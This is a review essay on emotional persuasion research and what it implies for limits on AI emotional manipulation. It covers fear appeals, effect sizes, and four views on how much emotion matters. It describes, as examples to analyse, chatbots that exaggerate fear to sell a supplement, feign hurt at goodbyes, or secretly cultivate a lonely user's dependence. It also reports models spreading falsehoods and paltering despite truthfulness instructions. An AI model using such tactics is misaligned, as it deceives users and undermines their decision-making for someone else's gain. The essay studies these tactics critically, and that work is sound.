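# Emotional persuasion research and the limits it suggests for AI emotional manipulation

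## What emotional manipulation is and how its effects are measured

Emotional manipulation is an attempt to change what someone believes or does by working on their feelings in a way that bypasses or weakens their reasoning. Since the early 1950s, psychologists have run experiments on a related technique, the frightening health message. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, can now detect signs of a user's mood in a conversation and adapt their replies to it, and no human reads most of these exchanges. How much influence this gives the models is disputed.

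### Feelings, appeals and persuasion

Affect is the general word for feeling. *The Arithmetic of Emotion* (Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues, 2016) defines it as a quality of goodness or badness that a person experiences as a feeling state. Affect includes emotions, which are fairly intense and have an object (fear of a particular dog), and moods, which are milder and need not have one. Arousal is a separate dimension that describes how activated or agitated a person is, whether the feeling is pleasant or unpleasant. Terror and elation are both high in arousal, while gloom and contentment are both low.

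Feelings also differ in their source. Affect is integral when it comes from the matter being decided, and incidental when it carries over from something else. In Västfjäll and colleagues' example of integral affect, a charity worker shows a passer-by a photograph of Rokia, a seven-year-old facing starvation, and the feeling it produces bears on whether to give. Petty and Briñol (2015), in *Emotion and persuasion*, illustrate incidental affect with a customer who feels queasy in a bank's disorienting lobby and immediately tells a survey taker that they dislike the bank. With more time to think, the customer might dismiss the lobby as irrelevant and remember that the bank pays the best interest rate in town. Distress about Rokia may be a reason to help her, but queasiness from the lobby is no reason to change banks. A chatbot can draw on either kind of feeling, such as a user's worry about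 the question they asked or the loneliness they brought to the conversation.

Persuasion is any attempt to change a belief or choice through communication. It includes honest argument and trickery, but not force. An emotional appeal is a message meant to persuade by making its audience feel something. A fear appeal is an emotional appeal that describes the harm that will follow if the audience ignores its advice. Both terms describe the message, whatever the audience's reaction. In *Affect-inducing cues in risk messages*, for instance, "fear" means the level of threat a message depicts, so an audience could in principle read a high-fear appeal calmly.

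### When an emotional appeal is manipulative

In one hypothetical conversation, a user tells a chatbot they have had pain in their chest and left arm for half an hour and plan to sleep it off. The chatbot replies that these can be signs of a heart attack, that people die because they wait, and that the user should call an ambulance now. In another, a user who is tired after a bad week but otherwise well mentions that their father died of heart disease. The chatbot replies that the father probably felt fine too, that the user's children could be next to lose a parent, and that a heart supplement is on offer until midnight.

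Both replies use fear, and the ambulance warning may well be the more frightening. But the fear it causes fits the user's situation, and its advice reduces the danger. The supplement reply causes fear out of proportion to the facts, ties it to a product that gives no protection, and adds a deadline that leaves little time to check. King (2026), in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, draws a similar contrast for Google DeepMind between a model that gives a person facts for a healthcare decision and one that uses fear to push them into a bad one. This contrast oversimplifies the distinction, since the ambulance warning both gives facts and uses fear.

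DeepMind's researchers have a more careful definition. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, divide persuasion into rational persuasion, which supplies relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence, and manipulation. A model's output is manipulative, on their definition, if it meets three conditions:

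- It is likely to shape, reinforce or change what people believe, prefer or do.
- It works by exploiting cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or by misrepresenting information.
- It is likely to subvert or degrade the person's decision-making along the way.

Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), who ran the laboratory's experiments on human participants, define manipulation more briefly in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* as influence that deliberately circumvents or diminishes a person's capacity to reason. El-Sayed and colleagues concede that manipulation is hard to separate from rational persuasion in practice. For example, a fitness coach may cite good evidence for exercise and shame the client's body in the same session.

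Philosophers have not agreed on a definition either. Robert Noggle's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026), sorts most rival accounts into three rough groups.

The definitions closest to DeepMind's treat manipulation as influence that bypasses reason. Taken literally, they cover very little. Subliminal advertising would qualify if it worked as people imagine, but a guilt trip would not, because its target is thinking the whole time. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum instead define manipulation as hidden influence, which the target is unaware of and could not easily notice. That fits misdirection but not nagging, which is hard to miss. Widening the definition to all non-rational influence makes it too broad, since it would class graphic pictures of the dangers of smoking as manipulation. If some appeals to emotion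 count as rational, the definition still has to specify which ones. More recent versions drop the idea of a bypass and define manipulation as making people respond worse to the reasons they have.

On the trickery account, a manipulator gets someone to adopt a faulty state of mind, such as a false belief or an emotion that doesn't suit the situation. This account distinguishes the two heart messages most clearly, because the fear is appropriate in one and exaggerated in the other. It applies less easily to peer pressure and emotional blackmail, where the target may see everything accurately and still give in.

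Those cases suit the pressure account, on which a manipulator makes it harder to refuse without going as far as coercion. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a doctor who makes clear that he or she will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient takes it without being convinced. A chatbot that acts hurt when a user says goodbye would be a similar case. Most philosophers who write about pressure claim only that it is one form of manipulation, and several count either trickery or pressure as manipulation, which leaves open why one word should cover both. Noggle's answer, from 2025, is that both work by inducing a mistake. Trickery induces a faulty state of mind, and pressure induces a choice against one's own better judgement. Shlomo Cohen doubts that any strict definition will fit and treats manipulation as a matter of degree.

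DeepMind's definition is adequate for studying chatbots if weakening someone's reasoning includes wearing them down until they act against their own judgement. Otherwise, it excludes the hurt goodbye. The word "deliberately" is also a problem, since it is unclear whether a language model has intentions at all. Noggle describes an algorithm that tries many versions of a screen and keeps whichever one raises purchases or time on the platform. The algorithm could end up using a tactic we would call manipulation in a human, though no human chose it. El-Sayed and colleagues avoid the problem by defining manipulative outputs by their likely effects, which researchers can study without deciding whether the model has intentions.

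### Harm in the process and harm in the outcome

Outcome harm is the damage that follows from what a person ends up believing or doing, while process harm is damage to their ability to decide for themselves, whatever they decide. El-Sayed and colleagues argue that manipulation always involves process harm, and that either rational or manipulative persuasion can lead to outcome harm. In their example of rational persuasion causing harm, an AI system uses sound arguments to persuade someone to eat more healthily, and the person then develops an eating disorder. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a man manipulates a woman into keeping to her decision to leave an abusive partner. She is better off, but it still seems that he should have found another way if he could. Cohen, however, holds that manipulation is not typically bad, because people use mild forms of it all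 the time to get past awkwardness and insecurity.

An experimenter has to choose which of the two harms to look for, and Akbulut and colleagues measure a proxy for each. For process harm, they use the cue rate (which they call "propensity"), the share of a model's replies that contain at least one manipulative tactic, such as an appeal to guilt or a false claim of urgency. For outcome harm, they compare changes in belief and behaviour between people who talked to a model and people who read information cards instead. Neither proxy measures harm directly. A change of mind is harmful only if it goes against the person's interests, and research ethics rule out inducing real harm to measure it. The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, makes significant harm part of its test.

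### How a model adapts to a user's mood

An emotionally adaptive model is a language model that infers a user's emotional state and changes its replies accordingly. Suppose a user writes at two in the morning, in clipped sentences, that they have failed another job interview. The model then goes through a loop:

1. It infers the state. The hour, the short sentences and the word "another" suggest discouragement.
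2. It chooses the reply. It might offer sympathy first and hold back the interview tips.
3. It observes the reaction and adjusts. If the user writes back at greater length and asks what to do next, the model moves on to the tips. If the answer is one word, it tries something else.

A good nurse does much the same, and nothing in the loop is manipulative by itself. The same three steps would also work for a model trying to sell the user a coaching course.

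Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensed but Not Told*, built a chatbot on the older OpenAI model GPT-4 Turbo to argue against participants' opinions. On each turn, it received heart-rate and pupil readings from the participant's headset. The researchers explicitly instructed it to infer the person's state, choose a tone and adapt without mentioning the signals. Most chatbots can use only the conversation. They may not need instructions to adapt, since training on human feedback can teach a model to adapt to users' preferences, as El-Sayed and colleagues note.

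A chatbot can keep adjusting its tone to a user even if it misreads their emotions. Wei and colleagues caution that their results do not show that the chatbot recognised anyone's emotions accurately. But a wrong guess still changes the tone, and the user's next message gives the model some sign of how they received it. A printed leaflet cannot be adjusted in this way, and El-Sayed and colleagues count this real-time adjustment among the reasons AI persuasion carries distinct risks.

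### How to read the numbers

Effect size (d) is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individuals vary. It allows researchers to pool studies that used different scales. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) pooled 248 samples of people and found an average d of 0.29 for fear appeals. If scores in both groups follow a bell curve of the same width, the average person who saw a fear appeal scored higher than about 61% of the comparison group, where 50% would mean no effect. This does not mean that the message persuaded 61% of its readers.

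A difference in percentage points is one percentage minus another. The same d can produce different percentage-point differences, depending on what share of the comparison group would take the advised action. If half would take it, a d of 0.29 raises the share to about 61%, a gain of 11 points. If only 10% would take it, the same d raises the share to about 16%, a gain of 6 points.

Odds ratios need more care. In Wei and colleagues' study, participants moved toward the chatbot's position in 25 of 47 conversations with the sensor data (53.2%) and in 12 of 46 without it (26.1%). Odds are the number of times something happened divided by the number of times it did not, so the odds of movement were 25/22, or 1.14, with the data and 12/34, or 0.35, without it. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of about 3.2. Movement was only about twice as likely with the data, so the odds ratio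 should not be read as "three times as likely". An odds ratio is close to the ratio of probabilities when the outcome is rare, but the gap grows as the outcome becomes more common. For example, an odds ratio of 3.2 raises a 1% chance to about 3%, and a 50% chance to about 76%.

Tannenbaum and colleagues convert an odds ratio to d by dividing its natural logarithm by 1.81. This turns Wei and colleagues' odds ratio of 3.2 into a d of roughly 0.64. Wei and colleagues had only 24 participants, however, and the 95% confidence interval for their odds ratio runs from 1.50 to 6.80, which is a d of about 0.2 to about 1.1.

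Persistence is the share of an immediate effect that remains at a later measurement. If a conversation leaves people 10 points above the comparison group on a 100-point scale, and they are still 4 points above it a month later, persistence is 40%. Both measurements need the comparison group because opinions also drift for other reasons. The percentage means little when the immediate effect was tiny, since a point of noise can halve or double it. Petty and Briñol's theory gives some reason to expect that attitudes last longer when people think more about the issue while forming them. The effect of a feeling that works as a quick cue, like the queasiness in the bank, should therefore persist less than the effect of one that makes people think.

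### Leverage

None of these measures isolates the contribution of emotion. Leverage is the change in a user's beliefs or choices that the emotional element adds to what the same content would achieve without it. Suppose 10 in 100 people with chest pain call an ambulance when they receive no message, 30 after a dry list of symptoms, and 42 after a frightening message with the same facts. The frightening message has a total effect of 32 percentage points, of which 20 come from the facts and 12 are leverage. Leverage is also distinct from manipulation. The frightening message has leverage but might save lives, and a guilt trip that fails is still manipulative even though it has no leverage.

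Measuring leverage therefore requires a comparison message with the same content and less emotion. Tannenbaum and colleagues' d of 0.29 combines such comparisons with others. When a study offered a choice, they compared the fear appeal with no message. If that wasn't possible, they used a neutral message, and they used a less frightening one only if there was no neutral message either. So some of the 0.29 may reflect what people learned from the messages.

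A suitable comparison message is hard to write. Asking a language model for an emotional version and a rational version does not work well. In *Mind What You Ask For* (2025), which covers 12 models, prompts for emotional persuasion raised nearly every linguistic marker of rational persuasion, and raised them more than prompts for rational persuasion did. In *Do Emotions Really Affect Argument Convincingness?*, Chen and Eger (2025) instead had OpenAI's GPT-4o rewrite existing arguments to evoke more or less emotion while keeping the meaning. Crowdworkers rated a sample of the pairs 4.5 out of 5 for similarity of content. Judges then compared each version with a separate argument for the same side, so that they would not just apply their own views on whether emotion should count. In over half of cases, changing the emotion did not change which argument they found more convincing. When it did,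 emotion helped more often than it hurt.

That comes close to measuring leverage, but the judges rated arguments and did not report whether they had changed their own minds. The two can differ, as when one of Wei and colleagues' participants called the chatbot's points quite valid but kept their opinion.

Two messages can also match in content but differ too little in the feelings they evoke. In *The Role of Fear, Hope, Message Fatigue, and Message Shocking Value*, an experiment on public support for monitoring wastewater for COVID-19, participants found the frightening, hopeful and purely informational messages about equally informative, as the design required. But the type of message accounted for only about 4% of the variation in how afraid they felt. If such a pair showed no leverage, it might be because the fear appeal frightened hardly anyone.

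Researchers can't write the comparison message for an adaptive model in advance, because each reply depends on what the user has just said. The closest substitute is to run the same model with the adaptation switched off. Wei and colleagues did this by removing both the sensor data and the instructions to act on it. The content of the conversations may also have changed, since an average of 68% of the adaptive chatbot's replies contained a question mark, compared with 92% of the non-adaptive chatbot's.

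## Four views of how much emotion matters and what to restrict

Few experiments compare an emotional reply with a plain one that has the same content, so researchers can still reasonably disagree about how much emotion helps a language model persuade people. They also disagree about what to restrict, which is partly a separate question. Someone could believe that guilt trips rarely work and still want to ban them, just as most people would object to an attempted fraud that fooled nobody.

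Most positions in the literature come close to one of four views. The information and relationship views are about where a model's influence comes from, while the process and fitting-emotion views are about which kinds of influence are wrong. Most people who defend these views qualify them.

### The information view

The information view holds that people change their minds mainly because a chatbot gives them a lot of relevant information, and that emotional technique adds little. The best support comes from the largest experiments on AI persuasion. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had models from early 2025 and before, including OpenAI's GPT-4.5, argue for political positions with British adults, using randomly assigned strategies. An instruction to supply facts and evidence persuaded people more than instructions to tell stories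 or to recast the issue in terms of the listener's moral values. Strategies that produced more checkable claims also tended to be more persuasive. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) concluded that models swayed voters with relevant facts and evidence rather than sophisticated psychological techniques.

In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) had a GPT-4 model argue against a conspiracy theory the participant believed, then removed one possible cause of its success at a time. The persuasive effect did not detectably shrink when they presented the exchange as a debate, shortened the replies or told the model to inform rather than persuade. It shrank a great deal only when they told the model not to use evidence or reasoned argument. In those conversations, the model used stories and described the harm the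 belief might do to other people.

Information may matter so much because, as Costello and colleagues point out, any human debunker knows only a small part of the evidence on the theories a stranger might bring up, while a model can answer the particular reasons a believer gives. Speed helps too. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), models lost their advantage over champion debaters when they had to write at human length and speed. Some observers find this reassuring. Stafford (2025), for example, says in the full title of *Language models are persuasive* that "that's a good thing".

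If the information view is right, a ban on emotional language would leave most of a model's influence in place, and limits should target false claims and hidden aims instead. Participants who talked to the debating models could barely tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones, so Hackenburg and colleagues expect accuracy to depend more on the people who build and deploy the models than on audiences. David Rand, a co-author of several of these studies, says in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* that "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth", but models that make more claims also tend to get more of them wrong.

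In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) told OpenAI's GPT-4o to use only accurate information. It became much worse at promoting conspiracy theories but remained about as good at debunking them. It still persuaded some people by arranging true facts misleadingly, which philosophers and psychologists call paltering, so a rule that each claim must be true would not stop all misleading persuasion. Models may also break such a rule. In a commentary quoted by Nature Asia (2025), Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai note that the models in Lin and colleagues' experiments spread inaccuracies even when explicitly told to stay truthful.

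The case for disclosing hidden aims rests on an experiment in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026). Labeling the chatbot as an AI made no meaningful difference to its influence, but the chatbot became considerably less persuasive when participants also learned which position it would argue for, by what method, and that it had instructions to conceal this. Costello, Pennycook and Rand had warned some of their participants that the AI would try to change their minds, with no detectable effect. These results may not conflict, since the warning revealed less and the study that used it could have detected only a large drop in persuasion.

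The researchers themselves do not conclude that emotion hardly matters. Hackenburg and colleagues stress in the *Levers* paper that the psychological strategies were weaker only as those particular models carried them out, and they propose no specific limit. Several of them then worked on *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), which found that the strategy that worked best on opinions was the weakest at getting people to sign a petition. Stirring participants' emotions was one of the strategies that did better. The researchers warn that experiments on opinions may mislead about behaviour.

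Information and emotion are also hard to separate. "People die because they wait" is a checkable claim, and it is frightening. Counting claims cannot show how much of its effect came from the fact and how much from the fear. Costello and colleagues' test doesn't measure emotional leverage either, because it removes the evidence but leaves the emotion in place.

Information can also persuade for bad reasons. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues could not tell whether each extra claim gave people another reason to agree or whether the sheer number of claims made the case look strong. If the number persuaded people, a stream of facts can exploit a mental shortcut much as a guilt trip does.

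The most direct evidence against the information view would be an experiment in which an emotional version of a message influenced people much more than a plain version with the same facts. A large difference in what people did would weaken the view more than a large difference in what they said they believed.

### The relationship view

Nearly all of that evidence comes from short conversations between a model and a stranger. According to the relationship view, averages from such conversations understate the influence of a system that observes one person, adapts to them and talks with them again the next day.

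In 2017, the legal scholar Karen Yeung coined the term "hypernudge" for a digital arrangement that tracks how each person responds and keeps adjusting to them. An ordinary nudge is fixed, like a canteen putting fruit at eye level for every customer. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, who define manipulation as hidden influence, worry about digital systems for a similar reason. A system with a detailed profile of someone can target their weak points in ways they will find hard to notice or contest. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum count lost money among the harms, but they see the harm to autonomy, a person's capacity to govern their own life, as deeper.

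*The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem et al., 2026) applies these ideas to chatbots. In one of its examples, a user writes that they feel alone and have no one to talk to. A model with a hidden aim of making the user dependent might present itself as the one place they can come to and say it knows how introverted they are. The reply would be warm and might contain nothing false.

A hypothetical case illustrates the argument about averages. Suppose guilt makes half of users more likely to renew a subscription and the other half less likely, by the same amount. An experiment that sends everyone the same guilt appeal will find no average effect, but a system that learns which users guilt persuades, and uses it only on them, will gain renewals. So an adaptive message can have considerable influence even when a fixed one has no average effect.

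How much a system can gain this way depends on how differently people respond to persuasion. The *Levers* experiments are evidence against the relationship view, because personalisation added little. Hackenburg and colleagues took this as support for theories that people respond to persuasion in much the same way. But they personalised with facts such as age, party and stated opinion. They did not test a model that tracked a user's mood from message to message, or one that had interacted with the user for months.

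The other half of the relationship view concerns attachment. Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School argues that people bond with companion apps through the same psychological systems by which they seek and give care. According to HBS AI Institute's *The Attachment Science Behind AI Companions*, a summary of his work, users show the usual signs of attachment. They want to stay close to the companion, feel distress at losing it, go to it for comfort, and draw enough security from it to get on with the rest of their lives. People can also become attached to a celebrity or a treasured object, but a companion app differs in that it answers back at any hour, is steadily affirming and carries little risk of rejection.

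De Freitas adds that companions also appear to need care. Because they act as if they had feelings, users can come to feel responsible for them and find it harder to leave when a companion seems hurt by a goodbye. Few people would stay for a machine they had no relationship with, but someone who has confided in a companion every night for a year may well stay. Many consumer apps earn money from engagement, so their makers have a reason to want this effect.

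On this view, limits should cover what a model may infer about a person's state, what information it may retain, whether its makers may train it to keep people talking, and whether it may pose as a being that needs the user. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum would start earlier, with less digital surveillance and more suspicion of personalisation in general. De Freitas's work also gives a reason to draw such limits carefully. He does not regard attachment as harmful in itself, since reliable support can do people good, and he lists abrupt app updates among the things that can turn a secure attachment into an anxious one. A rule that required every companion app to erase its memory of users overnight could therefore cause the distress it was meant to prevent.

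The relationship view would be hard to defend if an adaptive model proved no more influential than the same model without the adaptation, and if long acquaintance made people no easier to sway. Testing the effect of long acquaintance requires random assignment, because people who stay with an app for a year differ from those who leave after a day. As of 2026, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues listed repeated conversations as future work and noted that their persuaders and participants were all strangers to each other.

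### The process view

Both of those views make the case for limits depend on how much influence a model has. The process view holds that manipulation wrongs a person by how it treats their reasoning, even if it doesn't change what they believe or do, so the case for limits need not depend on influence.

Akbulut and colleagues draw on Noggle for the claim that manipulation is harmful pro tanto, meaning that it always counts against an action, though other considerations can outweigh it. One explanation in Noggle's survey is that a manipulator treats someone as a thing to operate rather than an agent to reason with. Even if a user sees through a false deadline and loses nothing, whoever set it was still trying to bypass the user's judgement.

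The practical argument is that developers can observe a model's replies before release, whereas the consequences for users come later and are hard to trace. Researchers may never be able to prove serious harm, given the ethical limits on experiments. Akbulut and colleagues add that effects too small to matter much to any one person could amount to a large harm across a society. The European Union's AI Act takes the opposite approach by applying a test of significant harm.

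Limits of this kind would apply to the tactics themselves, and the cue rate would measure compliance. El-Sayed and colleagues favour remedies that target how a model persuades, such as red teaming, in which testers try to provoke manipulative behaviour, and prompting models to classify manipulative text.

An objector may ask who wrongs the user when the tactic comes from a language model, since a model with no attitude towards the user cannot disrespect them. The philosopher Michael Klenk offers one answer. He holds that manipulators need not intend to mislead anyone, and are instead defined by carelessness about whether their influence shows people the reasons they have. By that standard, a company that trains a model on whatever keeps users talking, and never checks how the model does it, is careless and therefore to blame.

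A more serious worry is that the process view could justify banning almost anything, because no effect size can refute the claim that manipulation is wrong. But whether a particular tactic is manipulation depends partly on facts. Under El-Sayed and colleagues' definition, a manipulative tactic must be likely to weaken the person's decision-making. If people notice a guilt appeal, think it over and decide as well as they would have without it, the appeal does not meet the definition. Evidence like this would justify removing individual tactics from the list of those to restrict.

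Akbulut and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro and found that more manipulative cues did not reliably go with more changes of mind. Conversations with appeals to fear or guilt went with fewer. This is evidence against using the cue rate as an early warning of a model's effects on people. Defenders of the process view can accept this, because their argument doesn't depend on the tactics working. But anyone who supports a low cue rate as a way to reduce a model's influence needs a further argument.

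### The fitting-emotion view

Lists of manipulative cues, such as the one by Akbulut and colleagues, include appeals to fear and guilt. Defenders of the fitting-emotion view reply that fear, guilt and sympathy are often the right response to the facts, and that a model that couldn't appeal to them would warn and comfort people badly.

The philosophical groundwork comes from Martha Nussbaum, who argues in *Upheavals of Thought* (2001) that emotions are judgements about things that matter to a person's life and are not fully in their control. To fear a lump is to judge that it threatens something important. Such a judgement can be correct or mistaken, so an appeal to emotion can inform or mislead someone, just as a factual claim can. A person can therefore also feel too little. Someone with chest pain who reads a dry list of symptoms and goes calmly to bed has misunderstood their situation,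 even if they believe every item on the list.

Researchers who study warnings have reached similar conclusions. Paul Slovic, who co-wrote *The Arithmetic of Emotion*, has long argued that statistics about suffering fail to move people when they evoke no feeling. Health-communication researcher Kim Witte argued in her 1992 paper, *Putting the Fear Back into Fear Appeals*, that frightened people act on a danger if they believe they can do something about it, and otherwise try to get rid of the fear, for instance by denying the danger. A good warning therefore needs to explain what people can do about a threat as well as describe it.

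The same reasoning applies to guilt and comfort. Suppose a user tells a chatbot that they drove home drunk with their daughter in the back seat. Some guilt fits what they did, and a model that rushed to soothe it would mislead them about how serious the act was. A user whose brother has just died needs comfort rather than a neutral summary of the stages of grief.

Defenders of this view would hold models to a standard of fit, under which a model could evoke an emotion only if the facts warranted it, its strength was proportionate to them, and the model's advice addressed the cause of the emotion. The heart-attack warning meets this standard, but the supplement advertisement doesn't, and neither would a reply that talked someone out of a reasonable fear to keep them as a customer. A filter for emotional words would flag the warning and miss the false reassurance.

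The standard is hard to apply because a model has only what the user types to go on. A warning that suits most people with chest pain could be too much for a user who has panic attacks and asks about their heart every night. Fit is also not enough to justify stirring up an emotion. In *The Moralistic Fallacy* (2000), Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson separate whether an emotion fits its object from whether it is right or wise to feel it. A patient's fear before surgery may be fitting, but stoking it would still be cruel.

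A model's sympathy can also mislead. A friend's "I'm so sorry" is comforting partly because the friend is sorry. If a grieving user is comforted by believing that the model shares their sorrow, and it does not, the comfort depends on a false belief, even if their grief fits the loss. A model could avoid this by acknowledging the loss without claiming to feel sorrow.

Two kinds of evidence would count against the fitting-emotion view. If plain warnings got people to act just as often, and plain replies comforted them just as well, then removing emotion would do little harm. And if models often misidentified the emotion a situation called for, a cruder rule might do less harm than a standard they could not meet.

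### Where the views agree and where they part

The views overlap. Susser, for example, also co-wrote El-Sayed and colleagues' paper, and a person can think both that manipulation is wrong in itself and that adaptive systems make it more effective. The information and relationship views could each be right about different cases. The outcome of a single conversation about tax policy may depend on facts, while the decision to keep paying for a companion depends on attachment. The process and fitting-emotion views are compatible under the trickery account of manipulation, because that account treats inducing an emotion that does not suit the situation as manipulation.

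The supplement advertisement, with its false promise and exaggerated fear, is also wrong on all four views. The views differ more on the companion app that acts hurt at a goodbye. On the information view, its only clear fault is the false suggestion that it has feelings, while on the relationship view it is a central example of what limits should prevent.

The disagreements come down to five questions:

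- **Does emotion add to content?** Holders of the information view expect it to add little, at least to changes of opinion. Those who defend frightening warnings expect it to make a difference to what people do. The process view does not depend on the answer.
- **Does the effect last?** A fear that fades by morning will not change many votes, but it lasts long enough to sell a supplement before midnight. Fading also matters less if the model can revive the feeling the next day.
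- **Does adapting to a person add more?** If people respond to persuasion in much the same way, a model gains little by reading them. The existing evidence for similarity comes mostly from political arguments and fixed facts about the user, and moods may be different.
- **Does a continuing relationship change the answer?** Trust and a sense of responsibility could make a returning user easier to move than a stranger. Familiarity could also teach users to recognise the model's tactics and discount them.
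- **Which limits bind?** A limit binds if it reduces a model's power to manipulate, and not just the warmth of its tone. A truth rule leaves room for paltering, and a ban on guilt trips leaves a model free to find some other pressure that works on the same user. Limits on memory and inference might go deeper, but they would also take away what a model needs to judge whether a warning fits the person reading it.

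## Whether frightening people changes what they do

The modern debate about fear appeals began with an experiment on brushing teeth. In *Effects of Fear-Arousing Communications* (1953), Irving Janis and Seymour Feshbach compared three versions of a 15-minute illustrated lecture on dental hygiene, all with the same facts about tooth decay and the same advice. The strong version emphasized pain, disease and damage to the body. The moderate version described the same dangers more factually, and the minimal version hardly mentioned them. The researchers divided 200 Connecticut high-school students among the three lectures and a control group, and gave them questionnaires a week before the lectures, immediately after them and a week later.

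All three lectures taught the facts equally well. Students who heard the strong version found it more interesting but also disliked it more. A week later, they reported no significant change in their dental habits, while the minimal group reported the most change. The minimal group also best resisted a later message that contradicted the lecture. Because the facts and advice stayed the same, the experiment came close to isolating the effect of fear, which appeared to be negative.

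Janis and Feshbach suggested that the strong lecture left students tense and that its advice did not fully reassure them, so they had a motive to ignore or play down the threat. They described three defensive reactions, which *Appeal to fear in health care* lists as not paying attention, turning against the speaker, and avoiding or minimising the message. Their explanation belongs to the drive model. Shen and Dillard (2014) explain in *Threat, fear, and persuasion* that, in this model, fear is an unpleasant state that people try to end, much as thirst makes them look for water. Relief rewards them for following advice that ends the fear, but if the fear persists, they end it some other way, such as by denying the danger. The model led researchers to expect a moderate scare to work best and a severe one to backfire.

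According to an early review, *Psychic defenses against high fear appeals*, researchers replicated the dental study several times, but Howard Leventhal and his colleagues persuaded more Yale seniors to get a free tetanus shot with a high-fear message than with a more moderate one. Later evidence suggests it matters that a tetanus shot takes one visit, while brushing properly is a daily habit.

### Controlling the danger or controlling the fear

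Under the parallel process model that Leventhal proposed in 1970, a frightening message sets off two processes at once. In danger control, people think about the threat and what they could do about it. In fear control, they try to calm themselves, for instance by not thinking about the subject. The two can interfere with each other, and the message persuades only if danger control dominates. In this model, fear itself only hinders persuasion.

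Kim Witte's extended parallel process model, from 1992, gives fear a useful role and tries to predict which process will win. A person with chest pain who reads a warning about heart attacks would go through it as follows:

1. **They appraise the threat.** They judge how serious a heart attack would be and how likely it is that they are having one. Someone who believes that only old people have heart attacks feels little fear and ignores the warning.
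2. **They appraise their ability to cope.** If the threat seems real, they become frightened, and the fear makes them take in the advice. They ask whether an ambulance would help and whether they could call one.
3. **They control either the danger or the fear.** If the answer to both questions is yes, they call. If they live hours from a hospital, or dread the bill, they may decide that it is indigestion and stop reading.

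Most of the later research concerns the second step. A writer can influence it with an efficacy statement. In this part of a fear appeal, the writer says that the advised action works (response efficacy, as in "the vaccine prevents tetanus") and that the reader can do it (self-efficacy, as in "getting it is easy").

Witte's model implies that a frightening message without a coping statement should do little and may make people defensive. Witte and Allen (2000), in *A meta-analysis of fear appeals*, pooled the experiments available at the time and found results that fit the model. Strong fear appeals with strong coping statements changed behaviour most, and strong fear appeals with weak ones produced the most defensiveness.

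### What the largest review found

The most comprehensive test is the meta-analysis by Tannenbaum and colleagues, whose average effect the background section used as an example. They searched for experiments up to February 2015, considered 430 reports and kept 127 articles, which covered 27,372 people in 248 separate samples. For each sample, they combined whatever attitudes, intentions or behaviour the researchers had measured into one effect size. The table gives the main results. The 95% confidence interval is the range of average effects that fits the data reasonably well.

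| Comparison | d | 95% confidence interval | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| All fear appeals | 0.29 | 0.22 to 0.35 | 248 |
| With a coping statement | 0.43 | 0.31 to 0.55 | 92 |
| Without a coping statement | 0.21 | 0.13 to 0.29 | 154 |
| Advice to act once | 0.43 | 0.30 to 0.56 | 82 |
| Advice to act repeatedly | 0.21 | 0.14 to 0.29 | 166 |
| High fear compared with moderate fear | −0.05 | −0.34 to 0.24 | 21 |

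Fear appeals worked on average, and they worked about twice as well with a coping statement. They still had some effect without one, contrary to the stronger prediction that they would backfire. The review found no condition in which fear appeals reliably backfired. The closest case was 18 samples in which the message mentioned death and advised against something people do partly to feel good about themselves, such as tanning. The average effect there was −0.11, but the interval ran from −0.41 to 0.18.

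That finding is an average, and individual studies vary widely. An HIV-prevention experiment that Witte herself co-wrote in 1995 included a coping statement and still had an effect of −0.32. In a 2009 study by Wong and Cappella, the effect was 0.81 when the message included a coping statement and about zero when it did not. But in Wurtele and Maddux's 1987 experiment on exercise, the largest effect, 1.42, was in the group that received no coping statement. That comparison included only 40 people, so chance could account for much of the difference. An average over many samples is more informative than any one of these studies, although it can hide real differences between them.

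The average effect is also modest. Dolores Albarracín, the review's senior author, says in the University of Illinois' *There is something to fear* (2015) that fear appeals "should not be seen as a panacea". She also says that a fear appeal more than doubles the probability of change. That is hard to reconcile with a d of 0.29, which would raise a 10% rate of action only to about 16%.

### Frightening messages and frightened people

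The experimenters could control how much danger a message depicted but could not directly control how afraid people felt, and only 71 of the 248 samples included a measure of felt fear. In those samples, the fear appeals raised fear by a d of 1.00, so the average recipient was more afraid than about 84% of the comparison group. Persuasion, meaning changes in what people thought, intended or did, rose by a d of only 0.30 in the same samples, so the average recipient was more persuaded than about 62% of the comparison group.

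Studies of driving show a similar gap. In *The Impact of Threat Appeals on Fear Arousal and Driver Behavior* (2013), Carey, McDermott and Sarma found a correlation of 0.64 between receiving a threatening message and feeling afraid, equivalent to a d of roughly 1.7. In the 27 driving-safety samples that Tannenbaum and colleagues pooled, the average persuasive effect was 0.11, with an interval that included zero. The two reviews cover partly different studies, so the comparison is rough.

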